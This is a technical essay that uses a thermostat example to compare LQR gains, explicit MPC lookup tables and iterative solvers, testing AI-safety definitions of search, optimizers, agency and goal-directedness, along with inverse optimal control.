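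This controller compares stored cost formulas to find which one is valid at the present temperature, and it applies the rule whose formula gives the highest cost. The lower figure of 4.5 is the cost of removing all three degrees at once, which the machine can't do. The formulas give the cost of being at a temperature and cannot rank the inputs available there. Read literally, the search definition still seems to fit, because the controller goes through a list of rules and picks the one that scores highest on a stored function. Hubinger said of a badly labeled maze program that its objective is whatever it selects for. By that reasoning, this controller's objective would be a high cost, even though it is supposed to keep costs low and always applies the lowest-cost input the limits allow.

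With a quadratic cost, picking the largest value no longer works. In the room with limits, the lowest cost is 1.618x² in the middle region and 2.618x² − 3.236x + 2.618 in the region of full cooling. The second expression exceeds the first by (x − 1.618)², so it is larger on both sides of the border, and a controller that picked the larger value would cool a room already at the right temperature.

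Borrelli therefore uses what he calls a descriptor function. It has an affine formula for each region, and the formulas of two neighboring regions agree at their border but have different slopes. Which formula gives the larger value at the state therefore shows which side of the border the state is on. The controller starts with some region, compares its formula with those of its neighbors, and moves to a neighbor if the comparison shows that the state is on that neighbor's side.

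The slope of the optimal cost is usually a descriptor function or can be used to construct one. For the room, this slope is 3.236x in the middle region and 5.236x − 3.236 under full cooling, and the two are equal at x = 1.618. The control law also works as a descriptor function if neighboring regions have different gains. The controller then compares the inputs that two rows would give and stores nothing extra. For the room, it compares −0.618x with −1, as the program for the clipped gain does.

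So a controller can find the right row of the same table by testing temperatures, comparing slopes of the cost or comparing candidate inputs. The choice affects how much computation and storage the lookup needs. In Borrelli's example with a quadratic cost, four linked integrators and 213 regions, testing regions one by one took 2,114 arithmetic operations on average. The descriptor function needed 175 and reduced storage from 9,740 numbers to 1,065. A general quadratic solver needed 25,221 operations. If only one of the three lookup methods made the controller an optimizer, an engineer could make it a non-optimizer merely by switching to a faster lookup.

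### When a few steps of search amount to a gain

Gradient descent seems to be on the searching side of any line. It starts from a guess, calculates the derivative of the cost there and moves the guess in the direction in which the cost falls. For the small problem above, the derivative is 5.236u + 3.236x. With a step size of 0.2, each step replaces the guess u by

u − 0.2(5.236u + 3.236x) = −0.047u − 0.647x.

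Starting from u = 0, one step of the solver gives −0.647x, two give −0.617x and three give −0.618x. Each result is a fixed multiple of the state x, so a solver that always takes three steps returns the same input as multiplying x by −0.618, to within about one part in 10,000.

The reason is that the derivative of a quadratic cost is linear in both the guess and the state. Each step multiplies and adds, and several such operations in a row combine into one. After K steps, the input is

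−0.618(1 − (−0.047)ᴷ)x.

Other step sizes produce other gains:

| Number of steps | Gain, step size 0.1 | Gain, step size 0.191 | Gain, step size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.618 | 0.647 |
| 2 | 0.478 | 0.618 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.551 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

With a step size of 1/5.236, or about 0.191, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step from any starting guess. That step is the same calculation as setting the derivative to zero and solving for u.

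A programmer could turn the solver into the gain by simplifying the code in two steps. The original loop contains the model and the weights and computes the derivative from them. The first simplification reduces each pass to u ← −0.047u − 0.647x, where the weights no longer appear separately. The second replaces three passes with −0.618x, which removes the sequence of guesses. The loop produced by the first simplification is another case that meets only one of the two conditions, since it still improves a guess step by step but no longer contains an explicit objective.

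A defender of the search definition can accept all this and still point out that a machine running the loop stores −0.647x and then −0.617x in memory, while the gain's program never does. Because of this difference, only the loop recovers if someone overwrites a guess. But the gain can handle every temperature that the loop can.

The equivalence also depends on the starting guess. Solvers often start from their previous answer. If the previous input was v, one solver step gives −0.047v − 0.647x, which is still a fixed gain, but on both v and x instead of x alone. A controller could take one solver step per time step, and the machine would then carry out each guess as an input. In Demski's terms, the same sequence of numbers would be both selection and control.

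Limits and stopping rules turn the gain into a table. If the solver takes two steps and clips its guess to between −1 and 1 after each, then for a room that is too warm it returns −0.617x up to 1.545 degrees, 0.047 − 0.647x from there to 1.618, and −1 above that. Including the cold side, the table has five rows, compared with three in the exact table. Without limits, a solver that stops once the derivative is smaller than 0.01 takes more steps for larger errors. It returns 0 below 0.003 degrees, −0.647x up to 0.065, −0.617x up to 1.39, and −0.618x from there to 29. The program contains only a loop and a test, but it divides its inputs into ranges as a table does.

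For the purpose of verification, a solver with a capped number of iterations is a fixed function, which an engineer can examine as a whole before using it. *Verification of First-Order Methods for Parametric Quadratic Optimization* (2024) notes that several applications allow only a specific number of iterations per problem in real time, and checks whether that number is enough for every problem the solver could meet. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2024) treats K iterations as one map applied K times, a form that covers gradient descent and many other algorithms, and looks for the problem on which the result is still changing the most after K iterations. In the room without limits, for errors of up to ten degrees, a fourth step of size 0.2 would change the input by less than 0.0007.

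### Expanding a solver into branches

Other solvers search in a different space. *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) describes an active-set method as one that "searches for the active constraints at the optimum". The method keeps a working set, which is its current guess about which limits are active, and finds the best plan as if only those limits existed. If another limit blocks the way to that plan, the method stops there and adds that limit to the set. If the plan respects all the limits but a limit in the set has a negative multiplier, the method removes that limit. Otherwise it has finished.

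For the room with a two-step horizon, three rounds are enough. Suppose the error is three degrees and the solver starts from the plan 0, 0 with an empty working set.

1. Without limits, the best plan would be −1.85, −0.71. On the way there, the first input reaches −1, so the solver stops at −1, −0.38 and adds this limit.
2. With the first input fixed at −1, the best second input would be −1.24. The solver stops at −1 and adds that limit too.
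3. The plan is now −1, −1. Neither multiplier is negative, so this is the optimum.

The solver needs two rounds at an error of two degrees and one round at one degree. The number of rounds changes at errors of 1.618 and 2.618 degrees, which are the borders in the five-row table for the same problem. An engineer who wrote out every path through this solver would arrive at the same table.

Arnström and Axehill's method finds such paths for problems in general. It runs the solver for all states at once and splits the set of states whenever some of them would lead to a different change in the working set, so that all states in one part end up with the same sequence of changes. Some borders between parts may be curved, because the solver's intermediate guesses need not be affine in the state until it first removes a limit. The method is meant to find, before the controller is in use, the largest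 number of iterations the solver can take. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (2023) also derives a finite set of "archetypal" problems, the slowest of which takes as long as the slowest problem the solver can be given. An engineer then solves only these on the actual hardware and measures the longest time.

Capping the number of rounds cuts the branches short. If the solver had to stop after the first round at three degrees, it would return the plan −1, −0.38, which isn't the best but respects the limits, and its first input is already correct. Arnström and Axehill mention a gentler way to stop early, which is to accept slightly negative multipliers. Once an engineer has expanded the solver, each branch needs only stored formulas and comparisons, and the program no longer contains the cost function.

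This argument has limits, because any program that always stops within a fixed number of steps could in principle be expanded into branches, even a chess program with a time limit. The expanded chess program would not fit into any computer. A search is therefore not a lookup just because it could be written out as branches, though in the room the expansion has only five.

Engineers also build controllers that combine features of a solver and a table. Zeilinger, Jones and Morari, in *Real-time suboptimal Model Predictive Control using a combination of Explicit MPC*, combine a precomputed piecewise-affine approximation with optimization at runtime. *Simulation studies on regional predictive control* (2020) describes a controller that solves the problem for one state, derives from the solution an affine rule and the region where it applies, and reuses the rule until the state leaves that region.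 In a room that starts ten degrees too warm, with a two-step horizon, the controller runs its solver when the room is ten, two and one degrees too warm, and not again unless something disturbs the room. Under the search definition, it would be an optimizer only at the time steps when it runs the solver.

*On Region-Free Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Kvasnica, Takacs and colleagues, 2015) leaves the regions out of the table. For each possible set of active constraints, the controller stores formulas for the plan and its multipliers. At runtime it tries the sets until one passes the test for an optimum. When the temperature is three degrees too high, the set with no active constraints gives a first input of −1.85, which violates a limit, so the controller rejects that set and tries another.

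This looks like a search through candidate plans, and the ordinary table makes the same check in a different form. An engineer finds the border at 1.618 by solving for the temperatures x at which the plan −0.618x is at least −1, so checking that x is at most 1.618 is equivalent to checking the plan against its limit. The claim that the table searches only among rows, and never among actions, therefore depends on how the inequality is written.

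The answers for the programs discussed so far are as follows.

| Program | Does it search over actions? | Does it represent an objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative solver | Yes, by improving a guess | Yes |
| Formula applied to a stored model and cost | No | Yes |
| Stored gain | No | No |
| Table searched by region | Only if testing a row counts as testing its plan | No |
| Table searched by stored costs | It compares rows by cost, but not actions | It stores the cost of states, but not of actions |
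| Capped solver expanded into branches | Only if following a branch counts as rejecting a plan | No |

### Counting candidates

AI safety researchers have had a similar disagreement about trained networks. In one online discussion, a writer proposed that search is a matter of degree, and that a program is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best. Gradient descent was a central example, and a thermostat was the central counterexample. Under this definition, no sharp line is needed, and a solver that takes three steps can be only slightly more search-like than an LQR gain.

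However, counting candidates gives odd results for the room. To get within a tenth of a percent of the optimum, gradient descent needs ten steps with a step size of 0.1, three with 0.2 and one with 0.191. By this count, the worst-tuned of these solvers searches the most. With a step size of 0.4, the guesses are −1.29x, 0.12x and −1.43x, and they keep getting worse, so that solver can evaluate any number of candidates without optimizing anything.

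The same writer would not call five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters very search-like, because most of the optimization would come from whatever set up the starting point and the error signal. This suggests measuring the share of the improvement that the search provides. In the room, one step of size 0.2 from a guess of zero provides 99.8 percent of the possible reduction in cost, even though the solver considers only one new candidate. If the solver started from a good table instead, its share would be close to zero. The two ways of measuring degree can therefore give opposite results for the same loop.

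A participant in the discussion thought it strange to call Gauss-Jordan elimination a search, because this standard method for solving linear equations can compute an optimum directly, without evaluating any other possibility. The participant wrote that "an infinitely efficient search is just optimal control". As a search becomes more efficient, it spends less time on bad candidates and so becomes less search-like, until it never considers a suboptimal action. In the room example, that end point is the control law −0.618x.

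A participant in a different discussion argued that many problems can be solved exactly with calculus and approximated well with simple linear estimates, so a system that can't do calculus may still give good answers. The same may be true of systems that can control but not search. A scale from searching to looking up can still describe how a program spends its time, but it doesn't measure how strongly the program optimizes, because the programs at both ends of the scale in this example apply the same input.

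### A procedure that accepts many objectives

One of the writer's critics thought that enumerating actions was the wrong model of search. For this critic, a general search process takes a description of a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that does well on it. Trying every option is an inefficient way to do this. Gradient descent relies very little on evaluating the consequences of actions, and people solving hard problems mostly think about subproblems and analogies. The critic counts all of these as search because each method works for many objectives.

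Others objected that this would include Gauss-Jordan elimination and even lookup tables, or every way of solving a problem. The critic replied that it excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems.

This criterion is easier to apply to the room than a count of candidates. The solver that calculates the derivative from stored weights accepts other weights, and so does the formula K = abP / (r + b²P). The simplified loop and the stored gain don't, because somebody has already combined the weights into fixed numbers. The criterion therefore separates two versions of the same gradient descent loop that produce the same guesses, and it counts the formula as searching even though the formula considers no alternatives.

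This makes "search" a misleading name for the property, but the property itself is clear, and nobody has to decide whether three guesses are enough to count as a search. Whether a method has the property does depend on the class of objectives. The formula handles only quadratic costs without limits, while gradient descent works for many other smooth functions. A table may also accept some objectives, since the parameters in Arnström and Axehill's problems include reference signals (the values an engineer wants the plant to follow) as well as states. Controllers therefore differ in how many objectives they accept, and it is more useful to ask which objectives a controller accepts than whether it has the property at all.

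### How the work grows with the problem

A third reply concerns increasingly large problems rather than the single room. Trying 201 inputs is easy for a horizon of one step, but with ten steps there are 201¹⁰ plans, or about 10²³. Tables also grow exponentially. According to Arnström and Axehill, active-set solvers can also take exponential time in the worst case, but in practice their time often grows only polynomially, and some other methods are proven to always take polynomial time.

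A solver differs from a table in that only the table needs memory for every region. Borrelli's descriptor function saves almost 90% of the storage in his example, but it still needs a formula for each region, so storage still grows with the number of regions. Expanding a solver into branches creates the same problem.

The LQR gain doesn't fit the pattern. For a plant with ten states and three inputs, the gain has 30 numbers, while the model's A and B matrices have 130, and the gain doesn't grow with the horizon. The precomputed answer is smaller than the description of the problem, so a program that never searches can be compact and still optimal at every state. Growth therefore separates solvers from tables and brute force from gradient descent, but it doesn't separate all programs that search from all programs that don't.

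Comparing a controller's size with the size of the equivalent table is most useful when nobody can read the program. Suppose a 100-kilobyte controller returns the best input at every state of a plant, and a table of those inputs would take gigabytes. The controller can't contain that table, so it must work out at least part of each answer at runtime from something more compact. An observer could conclude this from the controller's size and performance alone, but still wouldn't know whether it uses a search, a formula or a regularity that the engineer has overlooked. If the plant's limits never become active, for example, a gain would be enough.

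## What each controller does when the goal, the plant or the limits change

Differences in what a controller accepts as a goal have no effect until the goal, the plant or the limits change. The room example then needs four cases instead of three, because the model and cost that a solver reads from memory can be out of date. The cases are the fixed gain of 0.618, the three-row table, a solver with its old model and cost, and a solver with both corrected. Both solvers use the terminal weight that gives the LQR gain.

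For starting errors x of up to one degree, where no limit is active at first, they compare as follows.

| Change | Fixed gain | Table | Solver, old model and cost | Solver, both updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on effort rises from 1 to 10 | Cost 5.64x² | Cost 5.64x² | Cost 5.64x² | Cost 3.70x² |
| Actuator works in reverse | Diverges | Diverges | Diverges | Converges |
| Actuator is three times as strong | Cost 5.11x² | Cost 5.11x² | Cost 5.11x² | Cost 1.10x² |
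| New setpoint | Follows after one changed number | Follows after one changed number | Follows after one changed number | Follows after one changed number |

In every row, the solver with old data does no better than the gain.

### A higher price for effort

Suppose electricity becomes expensive and the engineer raises the weight on u² from 1 to 10. The Riccati equation becomes P² = P + 10, so P is about 3.70 and the best gain falls to 0.270. The room should now cool more slowly, with an error of one degree shrinking to 0.73 after one step instead of 0.38.

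With a gain K and a weight r on effort, the total cost from an error of x is

(1 + rK²) / (1 − (1 − K)²) · x².

This gives 5.64x² for the old gain and 3.70x² for the new one, so the old gain's total is 52 percent higher. The old gain still removes the error quickly, but for a starting error of one degree its effort term is 4.47, compared with 1.56 for the new gain.

The old solver applies the same inputs as the old gain. It still finds the exact minimum of an outdated cost function, and it cannot infer the new price from temperature measurements.

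Although the solver computes its control inputs at runtime, its terminal weight was computed in advance from the old cost function. The engineer therefore has to update both that weight and the weight on effort. If only the weight on effort changes, a solver with a two-step horizon behaves like a gain of 0.193, and its cost is 6 percent above the minimum.

The engineer can also update the gain from 0.618 to 0.270, but somebody first has to calculate 0.270 from the new weight of 10, which the solver takes directly. In a controller with ten states and three inputs, changing one weight may change all 30 numbers in the gain.

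### A reversed actuator

Now suppose an electrician swaps two wires, so the machine heats when it should cool. The plant becomes x⁺ = x − u. With the old gain, the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.618x, as it was when a wrong bit reversed the gain's sign, and an error of one degree grows to 11 degrees in five steps. With the table, the error grows to only 5.6 degrees, because the table's output never exceeds full power, which adds one degree per step.

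The solver with the old model fails in the same way. When the room is one degree too warm, the solver forecasts an error of 0.38 degrees at the next step, but the error grows to 1.62. It then forecasts 0.62, and the error grows to 2.62. Solving the problem again at each step normally corrects for unexpected results, but here each correction pushes in the wrong direction. Nothing in the program compares the last forecast with what happened. Once somebody changes the model's b from 1 to −1, the solver's gain changes sign and the error again shrinks to 0.382 of its size at each step.

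### An actuator of the wrong strength

If the machine is g times as strong as the model assumes, the old gain gives x⁺ = (1 − 0.618g)x. The error shrinks as long as the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, which holds for any g between 0 and 3.24.

| Strength g | Closed loop with the old gain | Cost with the old gain | Best gain | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x⁺ = 0.69x | 2.64x² | 0.781 | 2.56x² |
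| 1 | x⁺ = 0.38x | 1.62x² | 0.618 | 1.62x² |
| 2 | x⁺ = −0.24x | 1.46x² | 0.414 | 1.21x² |
| 3 | x⁺ = −0.85x | 5.11x² | 0.303 | 1.10x² |
| 4 | x⁺ = −1.47x | No limit | 0.236 | 1.06x² |

At half strength, the old gain is within about 3 percent of the best. At triple strength, the room swings between too warm and too cold, and the swings die out slowly, while at four times the strength they grow.

The controller tolerates the change without adapting to it, because it multiplies by −0.618 in every row. Feedback leaves a margin for error even if the designer never thought about the actuator's strength.

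MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* gives a guarantee for LQR in continuous time, where the controller acts without pause. If the weights on state and input are positive and the cost has no terms that mix the two, the closed loop stays stable with any actuator more than half as strong as the model assumes. It also stays stable under a phase shift of up to 60 degrees, where phase shift measures the effect of a delay in the loop.

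The guarantee does not hold for controllers that act in steps. In the room example, the actuator's strength has an upper limit of 3.24 times its assumed value, because the controller cannot correct an overshoot until the next step. For the doubling plant, x⁺ = 2x + u, the LQR gain of 1.52 works only if the actuator has between 0.66 and 1.98 times its assumed strength, so the state would diverge at 60 percent.

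Even in continuous time, the guarantee requires the controller to measure the whole state. Ben Recht, in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), calls these margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion". In a famous example that Recht refers to as "There Are None", Doyle showed that a controller that estimates the state from noisy measurements can be extremely fragile if the model is wrong. The LQR gain is the same in both cases, so its tolerance depends on the whole loop, including the sensors.

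### A machine with other limits

When the limits change, the gain can outperform the table. Suppose a room starts ten degrees too warm, and a new machine can change its temperature by two degrees per step instead of one. The old table and the old solver still command at most one degree per step, and the total cost is about 395. Updating the solver reduces it to 238. The gain contains no limit that could be out of date. Its first command is −6.18, the machine delivers −2, and the result is exactly the same as the updated solver's.

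Clipping the gain happens to be optimal for the room, but not for the cart on its rail. When the cart is 20 units short of its target and approaching at 5.5, and its brakes can now deliver only half a unit, the two-step solver with the correct limit brakes by 0.375, because it can brake less hard at the next step. The old table and the old solver still brake by 0.25, and the clipped gain still speeds the cart up.

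### Goals as inputs of the table

A new setpoint is easier to handle than any of these changes. The controllers work with the difference between the measured and the desired temperature, so going from 20 °C to 23 °C means changing only one number in the program. Flint measures retargetability by how small a change gives a system a new target, and by that measure the four controllers are equal here.

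This is simple because the room needs no input to stay at a new temperature. To hold the doubling plant at a state of s, the controller must keep applying −s. With limits of ±1 and s = 0.5, the input can then fall by only 0.5 but rise by 1.5. The table's regions therefore depend on the setpoint, so shifting the old table is not enough.

The engineer can solve this by treating the setpoint as one more parameter beside the state. With a one-step horizon and the LQR terminal weight, the rule for the doubling plant is

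u = 0.516s − 1.516x,

clipped to ±1. The table still has three rows, but its regions are now strips in a plane with x on one axis and s on the other. It covers all setpoints in its range at once. Limits fit in the same way. If the room's machine can deliver at most m degrees per step, full cooling starts at x = 1.618m, which is a straight border in x and m.

*Explicit Distributed MPC* (2026) lists varying setpoints and the previous input among the quantities an engineer can add as parameters. The commercial table controller in MathWorks' *Explicit MPC Controller* also accepts a varying setpoint, which it reads at every step. If a parameter leaves the range that the table covers, the controller holds its last good input.

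Weights are different. For a horizon of one step, the room's solver minimizes ru² + P(x + u − s)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

(r + P)u = −P(x − s).

The setpoint s is only added, so the solution is affine in s. The weight r multiplies the unknown u, so solving for u means dividing by r + P, which makes the solution nonlinear in r. In larger problems the weights enter the matrix H, which describes the curvature of the cost. *A High-Performant Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programming Solver* (2024) gives the general requirement that H and the matrix that multiplies the inputs in the limits must be constant, while the linear part of the cost and the constants in the limits may be affine in the parameters. Some prices fit this form. For example, if a machine only cools, a charge proportional to the amount of cooling changes only the linear part of the cost.

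According to MathWorks' *Explicit MPC*, the company's table controllers do not support runtime updates of "weights, constraints or horizons". The method itself prevents updates to the weights and the horizon; a new horizon, for example, changes the number of unknowns. Only the software prevents updates to the constants in the limits, which the method allows as parameters.

*Self-tunable approximated explicit MPC* (2024) lets a weight change at runtime by storing two tables, one for its lowest value and one for its highest. The controller looks up an input in each and interpolates between them. In the room, with tables for effort weights of 1 and 10, interpolating at a weight of 5.5 would give a gain of 0.444, while the best gain is 0.345. The objective value is about 4 percent above its minimum, and the controller has to store and evaluate two tables instead of one.

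Adding parameters increases the work at design time, even when they fit in the table. *Explicit multiobjective model predictive control for nonlinear systems with symmetries* (2018) points out that this work grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A solver avoids this growth because it handles only the current setpoint and limits.

### Letting a routine do the updating

So far a person has updated the solver. A program could do some of this work. In the room, one step is enough to measure how the actuator affects the temperature, if nothing else disturbs it:

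b = (x⁺ − x) / u.

Suppose the wires are swapped and the room is one degree too warm. The controller applies −0.618 and the error rises to 1.618. After this one wrong step, the routine calculates b = 0.618 / (−0.618) = −1 and puts it into the gain formula, which gives −0.618. The next input is +1, which now cools the room, and the error falls to 0.618 and then to 0.236. With real sensors the routine would need more measurements, particularly near the target, where the inputs are small and noise can mask their effect.

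The routine could also pass the new b to the solver, which would produce the same inputs. In the room, a fixed gain with this routine recovers from the swapped wires but a solver without it does not, so runtime search is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptation there. A table is harder to combine with the routine. Jones and Kvasnica's table for a multicore processor took 196 seconds to compute, and the controller would have to use the old table until a new one was ready.

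No routine can detect a rise in the price of electricity from the temperature alone. Someone has to supply the new price, or a measure of success that a program can use to find better weights. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) describes such a program. It tries different weights for an MPC controller, choosing only those that meet a set requirement with high probability, and is designed to find the best ones in few attempts. It adjusts weights that were previously fixed, but the measure it uses to compare them is still fixed.

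### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this kind of adaptation the central test of agency. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy (the rule that maps what they observe to what they do) if their actions affected the world differently. The test is meant to exclude things that produce a good result by accident. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it keeps the water in, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

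"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse on an icy floor with three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right, but has a 25 percent chance of slipping and ending up on the opposite side. There is a 90 percent chance that the cheese is on the right, so the mouse should go right. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the wrong side, it should go left. A mouse that knew about the ice would change its policy, which makes it an agent.

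To make the test precise, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable in a causal model with a mechanism variable, which determines how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the policy responds. The experimenter then cuts the choice off from all its effects to check whether the policy was responding for the sake of a result. If it was, the response should disappear, because the mouse no longer has any reason to prefer one choice to another.

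The swapped wires in the room example correspond to the very slippery ice. Kenton and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, a thermostat connected to a heater that now cools. The existing thermostat keeps behaving as before, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat learned policies the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally not an agent.

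Whether a controller for the room passes the test depends on what counts as part of the system. The gain, the table and the solver with a stored model all fail on their own. Each passes if the system includes an engineer who knows about the wires. The gain and the solver also pass without the engineer if the system includes the routine that measures b.

The definition is also ambiguous about what counts as being aware of a change, which the system must be before anyone can expect it to adapt. One could say that the solver would adapt if informed, since its memory has a place for b, and writing −1 there changes its inputs correctly. The gain has no such place, so somebody could only overwrite K, which changes what the controller does without informing it of what has happened. If writing to memory counts as informing, the solver passes the test and the gain fails. But a program that stores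 the model and evaluates the formula for K at every step also passes, although it never searches.

### Replies to the adaptation test

Ryan Carey objected on the AI Alignment Forum to the researchers' own summary, zac_kenton (2022), *Discovering Agents*. He argued that applying the test to a physical system requires first knowing which part of it is the policy. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects evolution's decision, as a thermostat "inherits its agency from the humans that designed it". He contrasted such cases with what he called proper agents, which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again, but said his thoughts on these were only half developed. By this standard, the gain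 with its routine is closer to a proper agent than the bare solver is.

A table that takes the setpoint as an input shows how serious Carey's objection is. Suppose somebody raises the setpoint by three degrees. If x still measures the distance from the old temperature, the control input near the target changes from −0.618x to −0.618(x − 3). We can call this a new policy and say that the table has adapted to a new goal. But if we define the policy as −0.618(x − s), where s is the change in setpoint, and treat s as an observation, then only an observation has changed. The stored numbers are the same under both descriptions.

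Roman Leventov also objected, in a discussion of *Discovering Agents*, that most readers think of agents as physical systems, so a thermostat combined with its own design process is a strange candidate. He thought it dangerous to assume that policies change slowly while events happen quickly, because a person can change a policy after a single event. The routine for the swapped wires does this too, since it needs only one measured step to reverse the sign of the gain.

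### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

Later work replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and that the earlier algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. They instead measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by guessing at random.

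Their example, another mouse with two directions to choose from, applies directly to the room. Suppose the room is one degree too warm or one degree too cold, with equal probability, and the machine must heat or cool by one degree. A controller that always chooses correctly scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. One that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The score depends only on the choices, so it is the same for a gain, a table and a solver that make the same choices.

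If somebody swaps the wires, a controller that does not adapt always leaves the room two degrees from its target. It still scores 0.69, because always achieving the worst result is as predictable as always achieving the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative sign. The bare gain's score would then fall from 0.69 to −0.69, while the score of the gain with its routine would return to 0.69 after the first mistake. Comparing scores before and after a change would combine the measure with the adaptation test. MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar, because their measure covers only situations in which somebody has observed the system, but they leave it to future work. They also warn that the score depends heavily on which variables one measures.

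Measures of this kind are at an early stage. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes its results as "quite preliminary", and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for researchers to use in measurement. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no method, whether it examines behavior or internal mechanisms, can measure goal-directedness objectively.

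Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a related claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, using the thermostat as an example. They argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame, which includes a boundary around the system and a decision about which changes in behavior count as adaptation. A rule that maps each state to an action is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule is considered as a whole, since it always gives the same output for the same state. They quote Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive to something, so what matters is what it is adaptive to.

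The choice of frame may be arbitrary, but once someone has chosen one, tests in the room give definite results. The gain responds to the temperature and, if the setpoint is an input, to the setpoint. It does not respond to the price of electricity or the direction of the actuator, and anyone can check the latter by swapping the actuator's wires.

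## Whether a goal or a model can be read from the gain or the table

Suppose an engineer finds an undocumented controller that multiplies the room's temperature error by −0.618, and the engineer wants to know what its designer was trying to achieve. A designer starts with a plant and a cost and derives a rule for the input. Inverse optimal control is the reverse problem of finding a cost for which a given rule is optimal.

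Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, solved a few simple cases of the inverse problem. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem of finding all the costs that make a given control law optimal. He analyzed it completely for linear plants with one input, a measurable state and a quadratic cost with constant weights.

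### Costs that fit the gain

For the room, rearranging the Riccati equation gives the answer. If the plant is x⁺ = x + bu and the cost is qx² + ru² with r positive, the gain K is optimal when

q/r = K² / (1 − bK).

With b = 1 and K = 0.618, the numerator and the denominator are both 0.382, so the ratio is 1. The gain fixes only this ratio, because 10x² + 10u² ranks all plans in the same order as x² + u².

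The engineer needs to know the actuator's strength b to get this far. The same gain fits other costs if the plant is different:

| Plant | Ratio q/r for which 0.618 is optimal |
|---|---|
| x⁺ = x + 0.5u | 0.55 |
| x⁺ = x + u | 1 |
| x⁺ = x + 1.5u | 5.24 |
| x⁺ = x + 2u | None |

The formula also assumes that the designer minimized the cost over an infinite horizon. The first gain in this example, 0.6, came from a two-step horizon with equal weights. An engineer who mistook it for an infinite-horizon gain would calculate a ratio of 0.9 instead of 1. For the doubling plant, x⁺ = 2x + u, the one-step gain of 0.18 is optimal for the problem that produced it, but not for any infinite-horizon cost of this form.

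Even when the plant and the horizon are known, a small error in the gain can greatly change the inferred weights. In the room, a gain of 0.99 corresponds to a ratio of 98 and a gain of 0.999 to a ratio of 998. *Inverse linear-quadratic discrete-time finite-horizon optimal control for indistinguishable homogeneous agents* (2021) describes this difficulty for larger problems, where only one set of state weights is correct in theory but others can give practically the same gains. Any of these sets is good enough to predict behavior, so an observer may know what a controller will do without knowing its designer's priorities.

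### A gain that no ordinary cost explains

A gain of 1.5 also brings the room to its target. The closed loop is x⁺ = −0.5x, so the error changes sign and halves in size at every step. But the formula gives a ratio q/r of −4.5, so no cost qx² + ru² with q ≥ 0 and r > 0 makes this gain optimal.

Comparing it with a gain of 0.5 shows why. Starting from an error of one degree, the gain of 1.5 produces errors of −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125, while the gain of 0.5 produces 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The squared errors are equal, but the gain of 1.5 uses three times as much input at every step, so anyone who places any weight on reducing input should prefer 0.5.

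This problem arises because the controller acts in steps. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a test of optimality for plants with one input and discusses how the results differ from those in continuous time. If the room's controller could act continuously, the error would shrink without overshooting, and every positive gain K would be optimal for a ratio of K².

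The gain of 1.5 does minimize other cost functions. One is (u + 1.5x)², which is zero when u = −1.5x, as the controller sets it, and positive otherwise. The same construction works for any gain and any plant, so the engineer learns nothing new from it.

### The behavioral objective

Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioral objective more exactly as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, much as inverse optimal control infers a cost. For a system that is not an optimizer, they say, the recovered objective may score whatever the system does as 1 and anything else as 0. They consider such an objective neither interesting nor useful. The cost (u + 1.5x)² is a quadratic version of that objective.

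Asking whether a controller minimizes some cost becomes informative when the allowed costs are restricted. Every gain between 0 and 2 brings the room to its target, but only those below 1 are optimal for some cost qx² + ru² with positive weights. Saying that a controller minimizes such a cost therefore rules out half of the gains that work. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a quadratic cost to exist when the gain varies over time, so a time-varying gain can also fail to be optimal for any quadratic cost.

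The observer has to choose the restriction, and that choice can change the answer. Suppose the power company pays the room's owner to use electricity, and the cost is 4.5x² − u². Among the controllers that bring the room to its target, the gain of 1.5 is now optimal. Its total cost from an error of x is 3x², compared with 3.5x² for a gain of 1 and 5.67x² for a gain of 0.5. An observer who had assumed that effort always adds to the cost would have missed this objective.

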